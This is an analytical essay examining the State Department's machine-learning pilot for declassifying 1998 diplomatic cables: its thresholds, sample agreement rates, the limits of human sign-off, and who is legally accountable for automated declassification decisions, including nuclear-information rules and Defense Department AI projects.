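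The department's slides give two different thresholds for release. The diagrams put the thresholds at 0.10 for release and 0.90 for exemption, and the department's chief data scientist, Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, gave the committee the same figures. But the results tables for both 1997 and 1998 show the undecided range running from 0.01 to 0.90. This could be a typing error. If it isn't, the release threshold was a tenth of the one in the diagrams, and in the terms of the previous section, the department was treating one wrongful release as about as bad as 100 reviews. The error rate among releases, 0.71%, fits either threshold, so a reader would need a list of the scores to tell which one the team used.

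### The first split of the 1998 cables

In 2023 the department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998 that nobody had yet reviewed. Scoring them took about 20 minutes. The model marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for exemption, and left 47,218 undecided.

The accounts differ slightly on when the team retrained the model. Charlston says the data scientists had already retrained it on a reviewed sample of 1998 cables before this first split. Stehle and colleagues describe an initial model trained on decisions from 1995 to 1997, and put the retraining after the first split. Both can be right if the team retrained the model twice.

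Reviewers then checked a random sample of the cables marked for release and all of those marked for exemption. The department had worked out in advance how much agreement to expect. For the first check, it expected 99.3% and 81.4%, the same as the results of the 1997 test, so the check tested whether the model did as well on new cables as on old ones. The table covers both rounds of checking.

| | First round | Second round |
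|---|---|---|
| Marked for release | 60% | 91% |
| Marked for exemption | 1% | 1% |
| Undecided | 39% | 8% |
| Releases checked | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| Agreement on releases (expected) | 99.9% (99.3%) | 99.5% (99.0%) |
| Exemptions checked | 1,427 | 405 |
| Agreement on exemptions (expected) | 86.9% (81.4%) | 58.1% (85.0%) |

In the first round, reviewers agreed with 99.9% of the releases, so they objected to only one or two cables out of 1,587. They rejected about 187 of the 1,427 proposed exemptions. Both results were better than the department expected.

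### Retraining and the second split

The team retrained the model on the reviewers' decisions and ran it again. The undecided group shrank from 39% of the cables to 8%, or from about 47,000 to fewer than 10,000. Most of the cables that left it must have moved to the release group, which grew by more than 37,000.

It isn't obvious how checking about 2.5% of the model's confident decisions could have had the large effect that Stehle and colleagues credit it with. The first check produced only 3,014 human decisions, and about 94% of them confirmed the model's predictions. The team notes that manual review greatly reduced the number of undecided cables. So reviewers had probably settled many of these by hand before the second run, and the data scientists may have trained the model on those decisions too. The explanation matters to any agency hoping to copy the method, because a model that needs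 3,000 human decisions is much cheaper to run than one that needs 10,000.

The cables that moved into the release group had been too uncertain the first time. In 1997 the undecided group had contained exempt cables at eight times the rate of the release group, so the second release group was likely to contain more mistakes than the first, and it apparently did. Reviewers objected to 10 or 11 of the 2,037 releases in the second sample, a small share but about five times the earlier rate. The department had expected about 20.

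### The 58.1% result

The second check of exemptions went much worse. The model had marked 405 cables for continued secrecy, and reviewers would have released about 170 of them, compared with about 60 at the expected rate of agreement.

Stehle and colleagues report that the difference arose because reviewers had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, and that the problem went away once the department reinforced the policy with them. If they are right, reviewers were about to release cables that State's guidance protected, and the comparison with the software revealed the mistake.

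This explanation is plausible. The model had learned from several years of decisions, and reviewers had accepted 86.9% of its proposed exemptions shortly before. A sudden drop would be expected if some reviewers had begun to read a rule differently. A supervisor could confirm a misreading by comparing the disputed cables with the guide. The conflicts over the 1997 cables had already led the department to find inconsistencies in its reviewers' work.

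But the model had also changed between the two checks. The 405 cables were probably ones that it had not marked for exemption the first time, since reviewers had already checked all the earlier exemptions. Many may have come from the undecided group, which held the more ambiguous cables. If retraining had made the model too quick to propose exemptions, reviewers would have rejected more of them for good reason. The expected figure of 85% shows that the data team didn't foresee this, but it could still have happened.

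The team reports that the problem was resolved but gives no figure for agreement after the correction. Such a figure would help, but it would be hard to interpret if the reviewers knew that their first answers had been judged wrong, because they would also know which answer the department now wanted. A more convincing test would give the 405 cables to other reviewers who had the clarified guidance and didn't know the model's predictions.

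If the department's explanation is right, the 99.5% agreement on releases could be partly a result of the same misreading. A reviewer who misreads the guidance in favour of release will tend to agree with the model whenever it recommends release, even when both are wrong. The misreading may also have affected some of the reviewers' decisions on undecided cables during the 1998 review. Stehle and colleagues don't report whether anyone rechecked the releases or the undecided cables. They found the problem through the exemptions because a bias towards release produces disagreement there.

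### What people read in the end

State declassified 98% of the 1998 cables, so far as its own interests were concerned, and exempted 2%. People decided every exemption and also decided to release another 18% of the cables. For the remaining 80%, about 97,000 cables, the department accepted the model's prediction that they could be released.

Reviewers thus handled about 24,300 cables. Only 12% or 13% of the year's cables were still undecided after the second run, proposed for exemption, or included in the two samples of releases. The other 7% or 8% that reviewers handled were probably undecided cables they had settled before the second run, which would fit the remark about manual review.

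Officials' descriptions of this arrangement could give readers different impressions. Charlston wrote that human reviewers were confirming the model's results and would always exercise "final judgment". In the same article he credited the department with a willingness "to surrender some direct human oversight". A department report from early 2023, reproduced in the State Department slides, said more plainly that the cables with confident predictions needed "only minimal human quality control". All of these statements are compatible with the figures, but only the last would lead someone to guess that nobody had read four-fifths of the cables.

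Kirby explained that the software sorts the cables before reviewers make their first pass, in the same system they used before, and that reviewers can open any cable in any group. But the sorting indicates where the department thinks their time is best spent, and a team of about six that in most years couldn't read everything had little reason to explore the release group.

The department's 2023 report mentions extra controls to look for highly classified or sensitive information, but doesn't describe them. Stein told the committee that before putting cables online, staff would check them a final time for personal information and for material that other laws protect. He also thought a second model might one day check the work of the first.

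Jason Baron, a University of Maryland professor on the committee, asked what would happen if these checks failed. He pointed out that a 2% error rate on a million documents would mean 20,000 mistakes, and that one of them might end up in the Washington Post. Stein replied that this could happen on any day, that people make mistakes too, and that the alternative might be to release nothing. He admitted that he didn't have a great answer. His comparison with human error is reasonable but incomplete, because the department hasn't given a comparable error rate for the old system, in which keyword searches and triage left some cables unread.

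The exemption rate for 1998 is also lower than the 3.47% in the 1997 test. Part of the gap may come from exempt cables that the model missed, since they now count as declassified. But if it again missed one in eight, the rate would fall only from 3.47% to about 3%. The old triage may also have raised the 1997 rate. The test set of 78,023 cables was much smaller than a normal year's total, and if it consisted of the cables that reviewers had managed to read, it would have contained an unusually large share of sensitive ones. Sensitivities may also have differed between the two years.

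The department says the new method reduced the labour of reviewing cables by 80% and shortened the annual cycle to 20 weeks. Charlston had earlier estimated a labour reduction of over 60%, taking the data scientists' time into account.

### The programme since then

The programme's first cables became public in the autumn of 2023. Federal News Network described dozens of them, including a report from the embassy in Sofia about quarrels in the Bulgarian Socialist Party and a summary of Madeleine Albright's meeting with Nelson Mandela. Stein called the release the first of its kind to use machine learning. But these cables dated from late 1997, the test year, and Kirby said that people had already reviewed all the cables in the test. Finding no dangerous secrets in them would therefore reveal little about the 97,000 cables from 1998 that the department declassified on the model's prediction.

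In its June 2024 slides, the US Department of State put the number of cables "reviewed by AI" at 450,000 but didn't list the years they came from. Training and testing had used over 300,000 cables from 1995 to 1997, and the 1998 review added 121,536, for a total of more than 420,000. The 450,000 therefore probably includes the cables from 1995 to 1997. If so, people had already made decisions on most of the 450,000 cables before the AI reviewed them.

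At that point the department was still working on a model for referrals. The year before, Stein had told the department's historical advisory committee that the software was not very good at finding them, because it had far fewer examples to learn from. Staff were also designing a dashboard to monitor the model. In December 2024 Timothy Kootz, then the official in charge, told the committee that about 3% of cables had been exempted or referred, according to its minutes (Office of the Historian, *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024*, 2024).

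In 2024 the department moved on to cables from 1999, according to its March 2025 annual account of its freedom-of-information work, which still called the programme a pilot. The account gives no thresholds, samples or agreement rates for 1999, so 1998 remains the year with the fullest public record. The advisory committee might have obtained more detail, but it cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025), a summary of the official notice.

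By May 2026 the department was using the software routinely. In *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026), Federal News Network's report on a panel sponsored by a software vendor, Kootz said AI tools were already reviewing cables faster and more consistently than a human team could. He expected the number of cables to grow fivefold and the tools to handle the growth without a matching increase in staff.

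The 1998 proportions suggest that this will be difficult. If people had to read 20% of the roughly 650,000 cables from 2006, they would have 130,000 to review in a year, more than the entire 1998 collection. For a similar team to manage the work, the department would have to lower the human share to around 4%. It could do that by using a better model or by accepting more uncertain predictions. An outsider would need the agreement rates to know which it had done.

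### Extending the model to other records

Cables were the easiest records to start with because they have standard headers and subject tags. Stein expected the model to fail on an email with two or three kinds of attachment. He later said the technology struggled with PDFs, photographs and videos.

By 2024, the department had begun testing a version for files other than cables. Kirby mentioned memos and other correspondence, which were already causing problems in 2023. In its March 2025 account, the department was still exploring using the model on such records. Kootz's published remarks from 2026 concern cables, so there is no good evidence that the department has moved beyond testing the model on other files.

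The department has somewhat more time to prepare for email than its slides might suggest. The FedScoop article reports that the number of classified emails doubled every two years after 2001 and exceeded 12 million in 2018. That growth rate implies only about 33,000 in 2001, the year whose records reach the declassification deadline in 2026. At the same rate, emails would overtake cables around 2010, and records from that year won't reach the deadline until about 2035. By then the department would either need a model that works on email or have to let most classified email be declassified unread.

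The Office of the Historian also wants to use AI to speed up the declassification of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American diplomacy. John Powers, who directs declassification there, told the advisory committee in December 2024 that he hoped for results the following year. The minutes don't describe how people and software would divide the work. Because these volumes draw on the records of several agencies, declassifying them would depend heavily on referrals, which State's cable model has not recognised reliably.

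### The Defense Department's project

State's model learns from past decisions, while the Defense Department's project with the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security tries to connect written rules with the meaning of a passage. J.D. Smith, then head of the department's records and declassification division, gave the example of "kiloton", Federal News Network reported in June 2024. The word might describe a quantity of grain in an Agriculture Department paper and the power of a nuclear weapon in a Defense paper. Smith said software could now tell the two apart.

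If this works, it could show a reviewer which rule a passage appears to fall under, which State's score doesn't do, and the reviewer could then check this against the text. But Smith was describing a proof of concept, and he gave no error rates, thresholds or number of records reviewed. The project was due to produce a "playbook" for other agencies and then a request for proposals from industry. He and Michael Brundage of the Maryland laboratory insisted that declassification must remain "human-centric", according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024). State's officials also say that people will always be involved, yet they accept the model's prediction for 80% of cables, so we can't infer from the phrase how much a Defense reviewer would read.

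Smith's plans had grown by May 2026, when he told the vendor-sponsored panel that he wanted AI agents to identify and file records, add missing descriptions and carry out searches, while people moved to "oversight and administration". In one version, an official drafting a document would see a message saying that the document looked like an international agreement, and would click to choose the right file number. These tools manage records and leave open who would decide on declassification. They could still affect that decision 25 years later, since State's experience shows that a model can make mistakes because of how someone stored a record.

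### The Kennedy files and Britain

In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told a technology conference that US intelligence officials had used AI to scan files about President Kennedy's assassination for anything that should stay secret. She said this was much faster than having people look at every page. Comparing the exercise with State's would also require knowing how many pages people read afterwards and how often they overruled the software.

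In Britain, researchers such as McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis have treated software as an aid to the reviewer. The classifier gives the reviewer a prediction about a document that he or she will read anyway. This protects against classifier errors in documents that nobody reads, but it leaves the backlog largely unchanged. It also means that the software can affect the outcome only by influencing the reviewer's decision.

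## What human sign-off covers: every record, the exceptions or a sample

Sign-off means that a person makes a decision official, but how much that person knows about the records can vary greatly. A British reviewer who approves the opening of a document has read it, whereas the State Department, when it declassified its 1998 cables, adopted the software's recommendation on about 97,000 of them without anyone reading them.

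### Four arrangements

When sign-off covers **every record**, a person reads each one, sees the machine's advice and decides. The reviewer knows what the record contains and can catch both mistaken releases and mistaken exemptions. The State Department handles its proposed exemptions this way. But reading every record doesn't guarantee attention. According to an Office of Government Information Services transcript, Stein told the FOIA Advisory Committee that under the old procedure someone sat at a computer clicking "declassify" again and again. If 98% to 99% of cables can be released, a reviewer clicks "declassify" roughly 50 to 100 times for every exemption.

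When sign-off covers only the exceptions, the signatory reads the records that the software flags or can't decide on. The signatory knows those records well and can correct a needless flag, but knows only that the others scored below a threshold. A record that is exempt from declassification but scores low is released, and the procedure doesn't measure how often this happens.

In batch approval, people read a random sample of the records that the software has cleared, and an official approves the whole batch based on the result. The official knows roughly how often the software errs but not which unread records it got wrong. A sample can expose a broad failure, such as a database fault that gives thousands of cables the wrong score. Otherwise, reviewers correct only the errors in the sample, unless a bad result leads the agency to read more records or retrain the model. State Department officials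 wrote in FedScoop that they could retrain the model if reviewers contradicted enough of its decisions, but they didn't say how many.

**No person reviews the records before release.** Someone may have approved the model and its thresholds in advance, but without knowing anything about these particular records. Errors are noticed only after release, if at all. American law has long had a cruder version of this without software, because cables that nobody reviews lose their classification at 25 years.

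Suppose a batch contains 10,000 cables, of which 200 are exempt. The software clears 9,200 cables, including 40 exempt ones, and flags the other 800. If human readers never make mistakes, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Cables people read | Exempt cables released | What the signatory knows about the 9,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record | 10,000 | 0 | Their contents |
| Exceptions only | 800 | 40 | Their scores |
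| Exceptions, plus a 2% sample of the rest | 984 | About 39 | Their scores and an estimated error rate |
| No person, software decides all | 0 | 40 | Nothing beyond the model's earlier test results |

Checking the sample prevents about one wrongful release. Its main value is the estimate, which the official can use to decide whether to approve the other releases. In the last row, the software would also withhold the 640 harmless cables it flagged.

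State's procedure resembles the third row. As Stein told the committee, people check all three groups of cables. They read every cable in the undecided and exemption groups, but only about 2% of those marked for release.

### Testing the claim of "final judgment"

Charlston's article for the American Historical Association contains the strongest official claim about human control, that human experts exercise "final judgment". He supports it by describing what people do:

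1. They teach the machine.
2. They use it to provide initial recommendations.
3. They confirm the results.

The software learned from reviewers' decisions about other cables. Charlston describes it as multiplying the results of that earlier human review, but a reviewer who released a report on a trade dispute in 2021 formed no view about a similar report from 1998, which might quote someone who spoke in confidence. The software applies a pattern from the old decisions to the new cable, and someone would have to read that cable to judge whether the pattern fits.

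The recommendations are initial only if someone reviews the cable afterwards. People reviewed about 24,300 of the 121,536 cables. For the other roughly 97,000, the software's score was the last assessment of the text before declassification. Someone accepted the recommendations as a group without learning anything more about the individual cables.

Confirmation is the hardest part to assess, because it can mean reading a record or inferring from a sample that the software was probably right about it. Reviewers read each proposed exemption and confirmed or rejected it. Across both rounds, they also read 3,624 cables that the software had marked for release. From these samples, the department inferred that the software was usually right about the remaining releases.

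Charlston compares this with the quality control that reviewers would otherwise do on each other's work. The comparison leaves out the fact that a colleague has already read the cables outside the sample, whereas no person has read them when the software made the decisions.

So the claim holds for every exemption and every cable that people read, but not for most of the batch if "final judgment" means a judgment about each cable. In fairness, Charlston was writing in October 2023, while the review was still in progress, and he reported that the software had marked 60% of the cables for release by then.

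Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, similarly told the committee that the technology did the tedious parts and staff made the critical decisions. That would be true if every cable that needed a critical decision had an uncertain score, but the 1997 test had already shown that some exempt cables score low enough for release.

The US Department of State's June 2024 slides list four tasks that keep people "in the loop": labelling training data, checking quality, reviewing cables for which the model's confidence is low, and noticing when topics change. The list doesn't include reading each cable before its release.

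### The reply that people control the system

A defender of the programme could answer that this is the wrong standard. People wrote the declassification guidance, chose the thresholds, checked samples and retrained the model, and they could open any cable. Senior officials in any large organisation approve thousands of decisions they haven't examined, and we still say they are in charge. The old method also left cables unread.

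Most of this is right. Staff have real control over the thresholds, for example. In its 2023 slides for the committee, the State Department labelled the error rate "risk" and the labour saved "reward", and explained that staff adjust the thresholds to balance them. Choosing that balance is a policy decision, which the software can't make. The officials writing in FedScoop also named a lack of human oversight as one of three risks that the pilot allowed them to consider.

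But the reply supports a different claim, that people control the programme, which can be true even if nobody has considered whether a given cable identifies a source. A senior official who approves decisions without examining them usually relies on a subordinate who did, but here there was no such subordinate for four-fifths of the cables. Setting a threshold also requires different expertise from reading a cable. A data scientist may know what error rate a threshold will produce without knowing whether a minister's remark from 1998 would still cause trouble.

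The comparison with the old method is weaker than it first appears. The pilot used over 300,000 cables from 1995 to 1997 that people had already reviewed, and at most 133,000 cables came due in each of those years, or 399,000 in total. If the records are right, people left no more than a quarter of the cables unread under the old method, compared with 80% under the new one.

The department could accurately say that people decide every exemption and every uncertain case, and that it releases the remaining cables after checking a sample. This would still be quite reassuring, and it would direct attention to the sample, on which the case for releasing 97,000 unread cables largely depends.

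### What a sample of 2,037 cables proves

Stehle and colleagues report that reviewers agreed with the software on 99.5% of 2,037 cables in their second check of releases. The reviewers therefore disagreed on about 10 cables, or 0.49%. At that rate, the 97,000 unread cables would include about 480 wrongful releases.

Another random sample would probably have contained a few more or a few less. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for rare events:

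$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of disagreement (10/2,037), n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.27% to 0.90%, or about 260 to 880 of the unread cables. Eleven disagreements would also round to 99.5% agreement and would give a range of about 290 to 940.

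The department's own margin of error is wider. Stehle and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that the accepted predictions are 99% accurate, plus or minus 1%, so there could be anywhere from zero to about 1,900 wrongful releases.

One assumption behind the narrower range is that the sample was drawn at random from the same group as the unread cables. Stehle and colleagues call the sample of releases random, but they don't say whether the second draw covered all the cables then marked for release or only those added after retraining. If it covered only the new ones, which were probably riskier, the 0.49% rate wouldn't apply to the cables cleared in the first round, where the rate was about 0.1%. The central estimate would then fall from 480 to about 200.

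The calculation also assumes the reviewers were right. If they caught only 64% of exempt cables, as in the earlier example of moderate agreement, the 10 they found would imply about 16 in the sample, and the estimate for the unread cables would rise to about 750. Some of their objections may also have been mistaken, which would lower the estimate. The range applies only if the department released the cables using the model it had checked, without retraining it again.

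Under those assumptions, the sample is good evidence that the software wasn't failing badly. If 2% of its releases had been wrong, the rate in Baron's question to Stein, reviewers should have found about 41 exempt cables. The probability of finding 10 or fewer would have been less than one in a million.

The sample is much weaker evidence about rare but very harmful errors. Suppose one in 10,000 of the unread cables identified a source who is still alive. There would be about 10 such cables, but a sample of 2,037 would have only an 18% chance of containing any of them. The department hasn't published what the disputed cables contained, so we can't tell whether they involved informants or old diplomatic gossip.

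Reading more cables would narrow the range slowly. A sample four times as large, about 8,150 cables, would give a range of about 350 to 650 if the rate of disagreement stayed the same. It would add roughly a quarter to the number of cables people read for 1998. To find dangerous cables rather than estimate an average, the department would do better to read extra cables that scored just below the release threshold or that mention confidential conversations. It would then have to weight the results before applying them to the whole batch.

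Stehle and colleagues list a lower risk of accidental declassification among the programme's benefits, but the figures don't establish this. If the old method had left a quarter of the 1998 cables (about 30,000) unread, 1.6% of them would have had to be exempt to produce 480 wrongful releases. Reviewers exempted 3.47% of the 1997 test cables, but they tried to read the riskiest ones first, so the rate among the unread cables was probably much lower. The old method may therefore have released fewer than 480 exempt cables unread. Its reviewers also missed some exempt cables among those they read, at a rate nobody has published, and the method would have left far more cables unread as their number grew.

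### Why agreement alone says little

Releasing every 1998 cable would have matched 98% of the final outcomes and protected no secrets. An official can therefore learn almost nothing from a tool's 98% agreement with reviewers about whether it can recognise an exempt cable.

The final outcomes are also a poor test of the software, because they include its own predictions. For four-fifths of the cables, the department accepted the software's recommendation as the official outcome, so the two match perfectly however many exempt cables the software missed.

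The sample avoids this circularity because people read the cables, but the 99.5% still has to be compared with the number of exempt cables in the batch. Suppose software clears 95,000 of 100,000 cables, including 475 that are exempt. Reviewers who checked a large sample would agree with 99.5% of the releases in every row below. The table assumes people then identify every exempt cable among the other 5,000.

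| Exempt cables in the batch | Missed | Caught | Share caught | Agreement if everything were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 475 | 3,525 | 88% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 475 | 1,525 | 76% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 475 | 525 | 53% | 99% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 99.5% |

The share of exempt records caught is more informative, because a rule that releases everything scores zero on it. This is the true-positive rate from the first section, applied to the software and the reviewers together. In the 1997 test, the software marked about one in eight exempt cables for release, so together they would have caught at most 87%.

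We can only estimate the share caught in 1998. The department exempted 2% of the cables, or about 2,430. If it missed another 480, it caught about 84% of the cables it should have exempted. The sampling range of 260 to 880 missed cables puts that share between 73% and 90%, though it could be somewhat outside this range because the 2% is rounded. The 84% estimate is close to the 1997 result, which suggests that the software did about as well on new cables as in the test.

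Catching 84% of exempt cables may be acceptable if releasing most of the missed ones would cause only embarrassment. But the same review can also be described as having "99.5% agreement", and an official asked to approve it would probably ask harder questions after hearing the 84% figure. A full report would give both figures and the number of harmless cables wrongly exempted, because a tool that cleared nothing would catch every secret.

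### Blind quality control

All these estimates assume that the reviewers reached their own conclusions. If a reviewer approves a cable for release because the software marked it for release, that decision still raises the agreement rate and so counts as evidence that the software was right.

Even a little deference could distort the result. Suppose that reviewers working alone would have objected to 20 of the 2,037 cables, but let 10 of those 20 pass after seeing the software's answer. They would report 10 disagreements, the same number State found, but the true rate would be 1% and the unread cables would include about 950 exempt ones. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

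In a blind check, reviewers decide each cable without knowing the software's recommendation. The agency has to hide the score, remove any label or folder that reveals the recommendation, and mix in cables from the other groups. Otherwise, reviewers who know that every cable comes from the release group also know what the software recommended. The agency can also include cables that experts have already agreed are exempt, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

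The public record does not show whether State's checks of the 1998 cables were blind, but the available descriptions suggest they may not have been. Kirby described software that sorted the cables before reviewers saw them, and the officials writing in FedScoop described giving reviewers a share of the confident decisions "for confirmation". Neither description mentions a separate blind sample, though that does not rule one out.

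Two other comparisons were, in effect, blind. Reviewers decided the 1997 cables before anyone showed them where the model disagreed. They also decided the 1998 retraining sample before the retrained model scored it, and Charlston wrote that this sample provided an easy check on the software. But the model had learned from the reviewers' decisions on that sample, so agreement would mainly show that it could reproduce them.

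That makes the 1997 test the best published evidence on this point. Reviewers had exempted 0.71% of the cables that the model marked for release. At that rate, the first check of 1998 releases should have produced about 11 objections, but reviewers made only one or two. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Reviewers could have deferred to the model, but retraining could also have improved the model, or the year could have had fewer sensitive cables.

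The reviewers also rejected more than 350 of the software's proposed exemptions over the two rounds, which is evidence that they weren't simply accepting its recommendations. However, reviewers inclined towards release could have rejected those exemptions and still accepted its proposed releases too easily.

The department could still find out by mixing about 2,000 of the unread releases with 2,000 cables from the other groups and giving them to reviewers who hadn't worked on the 1998 collection. At the old pace of roughly 100,000 cables a year, the review would take the team about two weeks.

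## Who answers for a declassification decision

The State Department declassified 97,000 cables without anyone reading them. Suppose one of them names an informant who is still alive. A newspaper prints the name, the informant's government arrests him, and reporters ask who decided to release the cable.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives a standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior or a congressional committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens notes elsewhere that the actor can be an agency as well as an individual, so "the State Department" is a possible answer to the reporters, although they still wouldn't know which person accepted the risk.

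Accountability differs from causal responsibility. The diplomat who typed the name in 1998, the reviewers whose old decisions trained the model and the data scientist who set the threshold all helped to cause the release, but that alone doesn't oblige any of them to explain it. Accountability also differs from legal liability, under which a court can impose a penalty or award compensation. The executive order on classification creates no right enforceable in court against the government or its employees, so the informant couldn't sue under it, even if an official had to explain the release to a superior.

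Transparency only gives outsiders information. A historian who finds State's published agreement rates worrying can't make the department reply. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold the official to account. State's officials showed some of the virtue when they discussed their pilot's errors with an advisory committee, but the informant's case depends on the mechanism.

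### Who has the power to declassify

Executive Order 13526, in the text that the Obama White House published, gives four kinds of official the power to declassify information:

- the official who authorised the original classification, if still in the same post;
- that official's current successor;
- a supervisor of either of them;
- anyone to whom the agency head, or the senior official in charge of the agency's classification programme, has delegated the power in writing.

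The first three must also hold original classification authority, the power to classify information in the first place. After 25 years, the official who made the original decision has nearly always left the post, so routine review presumably falls to people with a written delegation.

On any ordinary reading, a computer program is not an "official". The order defines declassification as an "authorized change" in the status of information, so a score of 0.02 has no legal effect until an authorised person acts on it or the automatic date arrives. The order specifies who may decide, but it contains little about how carefully they must do so and doesn't require them to have read the record.

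The power to declassify can be exercised loosely. In July 2026 President Trump said he had told Bill Pulte, then acting director of national intelligence, "You can declassify whatever you want", according to Reuters' *Trump says his acting spy chief is free to declassify records*. The order gives the director a narrower power, which covers intelligence sources, methods and activities, and requires him to consult the head of the originating agency first. Trump gave his permission on his own authority as President, without specifying what Pulte should read.

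The 1998 cables were due for automatic declassification on 31 December 2023. An official who accepted the model's release predictions before then was using a delegated power. After that date, the order itself declassified most cables that nobody had exempted, so a model's recommendation to release often amounts to advice not to claim an exemption. A recommendation to exempt has no effect unless staff acting for the agency head adopt it.

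In exceptional cases, the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the need to protect information that still qualifies for secrecy. The order leaves that judgement to the discretion of the agency head or the senior official for classification. A model trained on exemptions can't make it, and its output could even keep a reviewer from noticing that the judgement is needed, since a high score shows only that similar cables stayed secret.

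An official can release thousands of cables as a batch, but once a cable has been made public under proper authority, the State Department can reclassify it only if the Secretary of State, as agency head, personally approves in writing, based on a decision about that document. The department must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which is hardly possible once a newspaper has printed it.

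In Britain, departments select their records and decide which exemptions to claim. Under the Public Records Act 1958, a department needs a minister's approval to keep records past the transfer date. British documents are reviewed before they open, so if a file naming an informant were released, a reviewer could normally explain why it had seemed safe to open.

### Whether the rules cover automated decisions

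The order has no provision on decisions made by software, but it directs the National Declassification Center to coordinate the use of new technologies to "support declassification activities", wording that suits a tool that advises or sorts. The order neither permits nor forbids an official to approve a batch based on a model's scores.

The rules for classifying information are stricter than those for declassifying it. The official who first classifies information must be an individual with written authority, and must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The document has to show that official's name and position, or a personal identifier, and a concise reason for classification. Someone who later applies a classification guide to a new document must be identifiable too. For declassified records, the order itself requires only a mark showing that they have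 been declassified, and leaves the details to directives. The order therefore guarantees a name and a reason to a forum questioning a decision to classify, but not to one questioning a decision to declassify.

The Defense Department may soon test these rules. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered in a memorandum a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. In an August notice, the Air Force blamed the current manual process for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the department's paper backlog at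 about 140 million pages.

"Authoritative reference" could mean a database of people's past decisions or a system whose answers officials are expected to follow. Under the present order, a person would still have to make each original decision and be able to describe the damage. But if officials are expected to follow the system's answers, that person might get the description from the software. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, asked Lawrence whether anyone would catch information that the system had misclassified and shared.

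The memorandum also covers declassification and assigns responsibility for the trial. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force secretary runs the trial, while the under secretary for intelligence and security oversees it and must issue supporting policies. Those policies could specify who answers for a single document. Broader rules for AI in national security systems may also matter. Trump gave officials 90 days to write them in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, though its account of the order doesn't mention declassification.

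### Nuclear information and the Kyl-Lott amendment

The rule that unread records open at 25 years does not apply to nuclear secrets, which Congress controls by statute. Restricted Data covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of the weapons, such as the size and location of stockpiles.

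In 1998 Congress feared that agencies were accidentally releasing such information as they hurried through old files, so it passed an amendment requiring page-by-page review. The Federation of American Scientists expected this to halt all automatic declassification for at least several months. A second amendment the following year extended the checks to records that agencies had already declassified. The two together became known as the Kyl-Lott amendment.

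John Carlin, then head of the National Archives, opposed the first measure "vehemently", according to the Reporters Committee's *Congress suspends presidents declassification order*. He wrote that most classified records contained no Restricted Data, that searching them all for a few misfiled documents would waste time, and that there was "no evidence" that declassification had affected the spread of nuclear weapons. State later made a similar argument about wasted effort in favor of its software.

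The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* bars an agency from declassifying a record under the order unless the agency has reviewed it page by page for nuclear information. The agency can skip this review only for records it has found "highly unlikely" to contain such information, under criteria in a plan that the Energy Secretary and the Archivist draw up. If the review finds nuclear information, the record stays classified until the Energy Secretary and the head of the agency that holds it decide it is suitable for release. Congress moved the provision to a new place in the law in December 2025.

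This is the only primary text here that mentions automation in declassification. The plan must state how far agencies will use "automated declassification technologies" to protect nuclear information from accidental release. So Congress expected machines to help find secrets, but it didn't say whether a machine can carry out the page-by-page review. It seems safer to assume that a person must do it, because the plan must also provide for training and supervising personnel to recognise nuclear information, which suggests that Congress had people in mind. One could argue that a machine is enough, since the duty falls on "the agency" and the text doesn't mention a human reader, but an agency that relied on this argument would be taking a legal risk.

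A low score from State's model wouldn't be enough under either interpretation, because the model predicts State's own exemptions. A cable about where American warheads were stored in Europe might contain nothing that State's reviewers usually exempt. To release cables unread, the department needs a separate finding that they are highly unlikely to contain nuclear information. It isn't clear how the department made that finding for the 97,000 cables.

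Kyl-Lott also provides more accountability than the order does for a routine release. The Energy Secretary must report accidental releases of nuclear information to the armed services committees of Congress and the President's national security adviser. The original text, reproduced in an Army copy titled *Kyl Lott Amendments*, required the secretary to notify them within 30 days of each new release. The secretary now reports in every even-numbered year on releases discovered in the previous two years. Overseers who hear of an error up to two years later can still ask about the procedure, but they will have more trouble finding out what an individual reviewer was thinking.

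### Penalties for the two errors

On paper, the order treats both kinds of error as misconduct. It provides for sanctions against officials and contractors who knowingly, wilfully or negligently disclose properly classified information to unauthorised people, and against those who classify information, or keep it classified, against the rules. Sanctions for either range from a reprimand to suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access to classified information. An agency must also remove the classification authority of anyone who shows reckless disregard or a pattern of error in applying the standards, but no equivalent rule requires it to switch off a model that makes the same mistakes.

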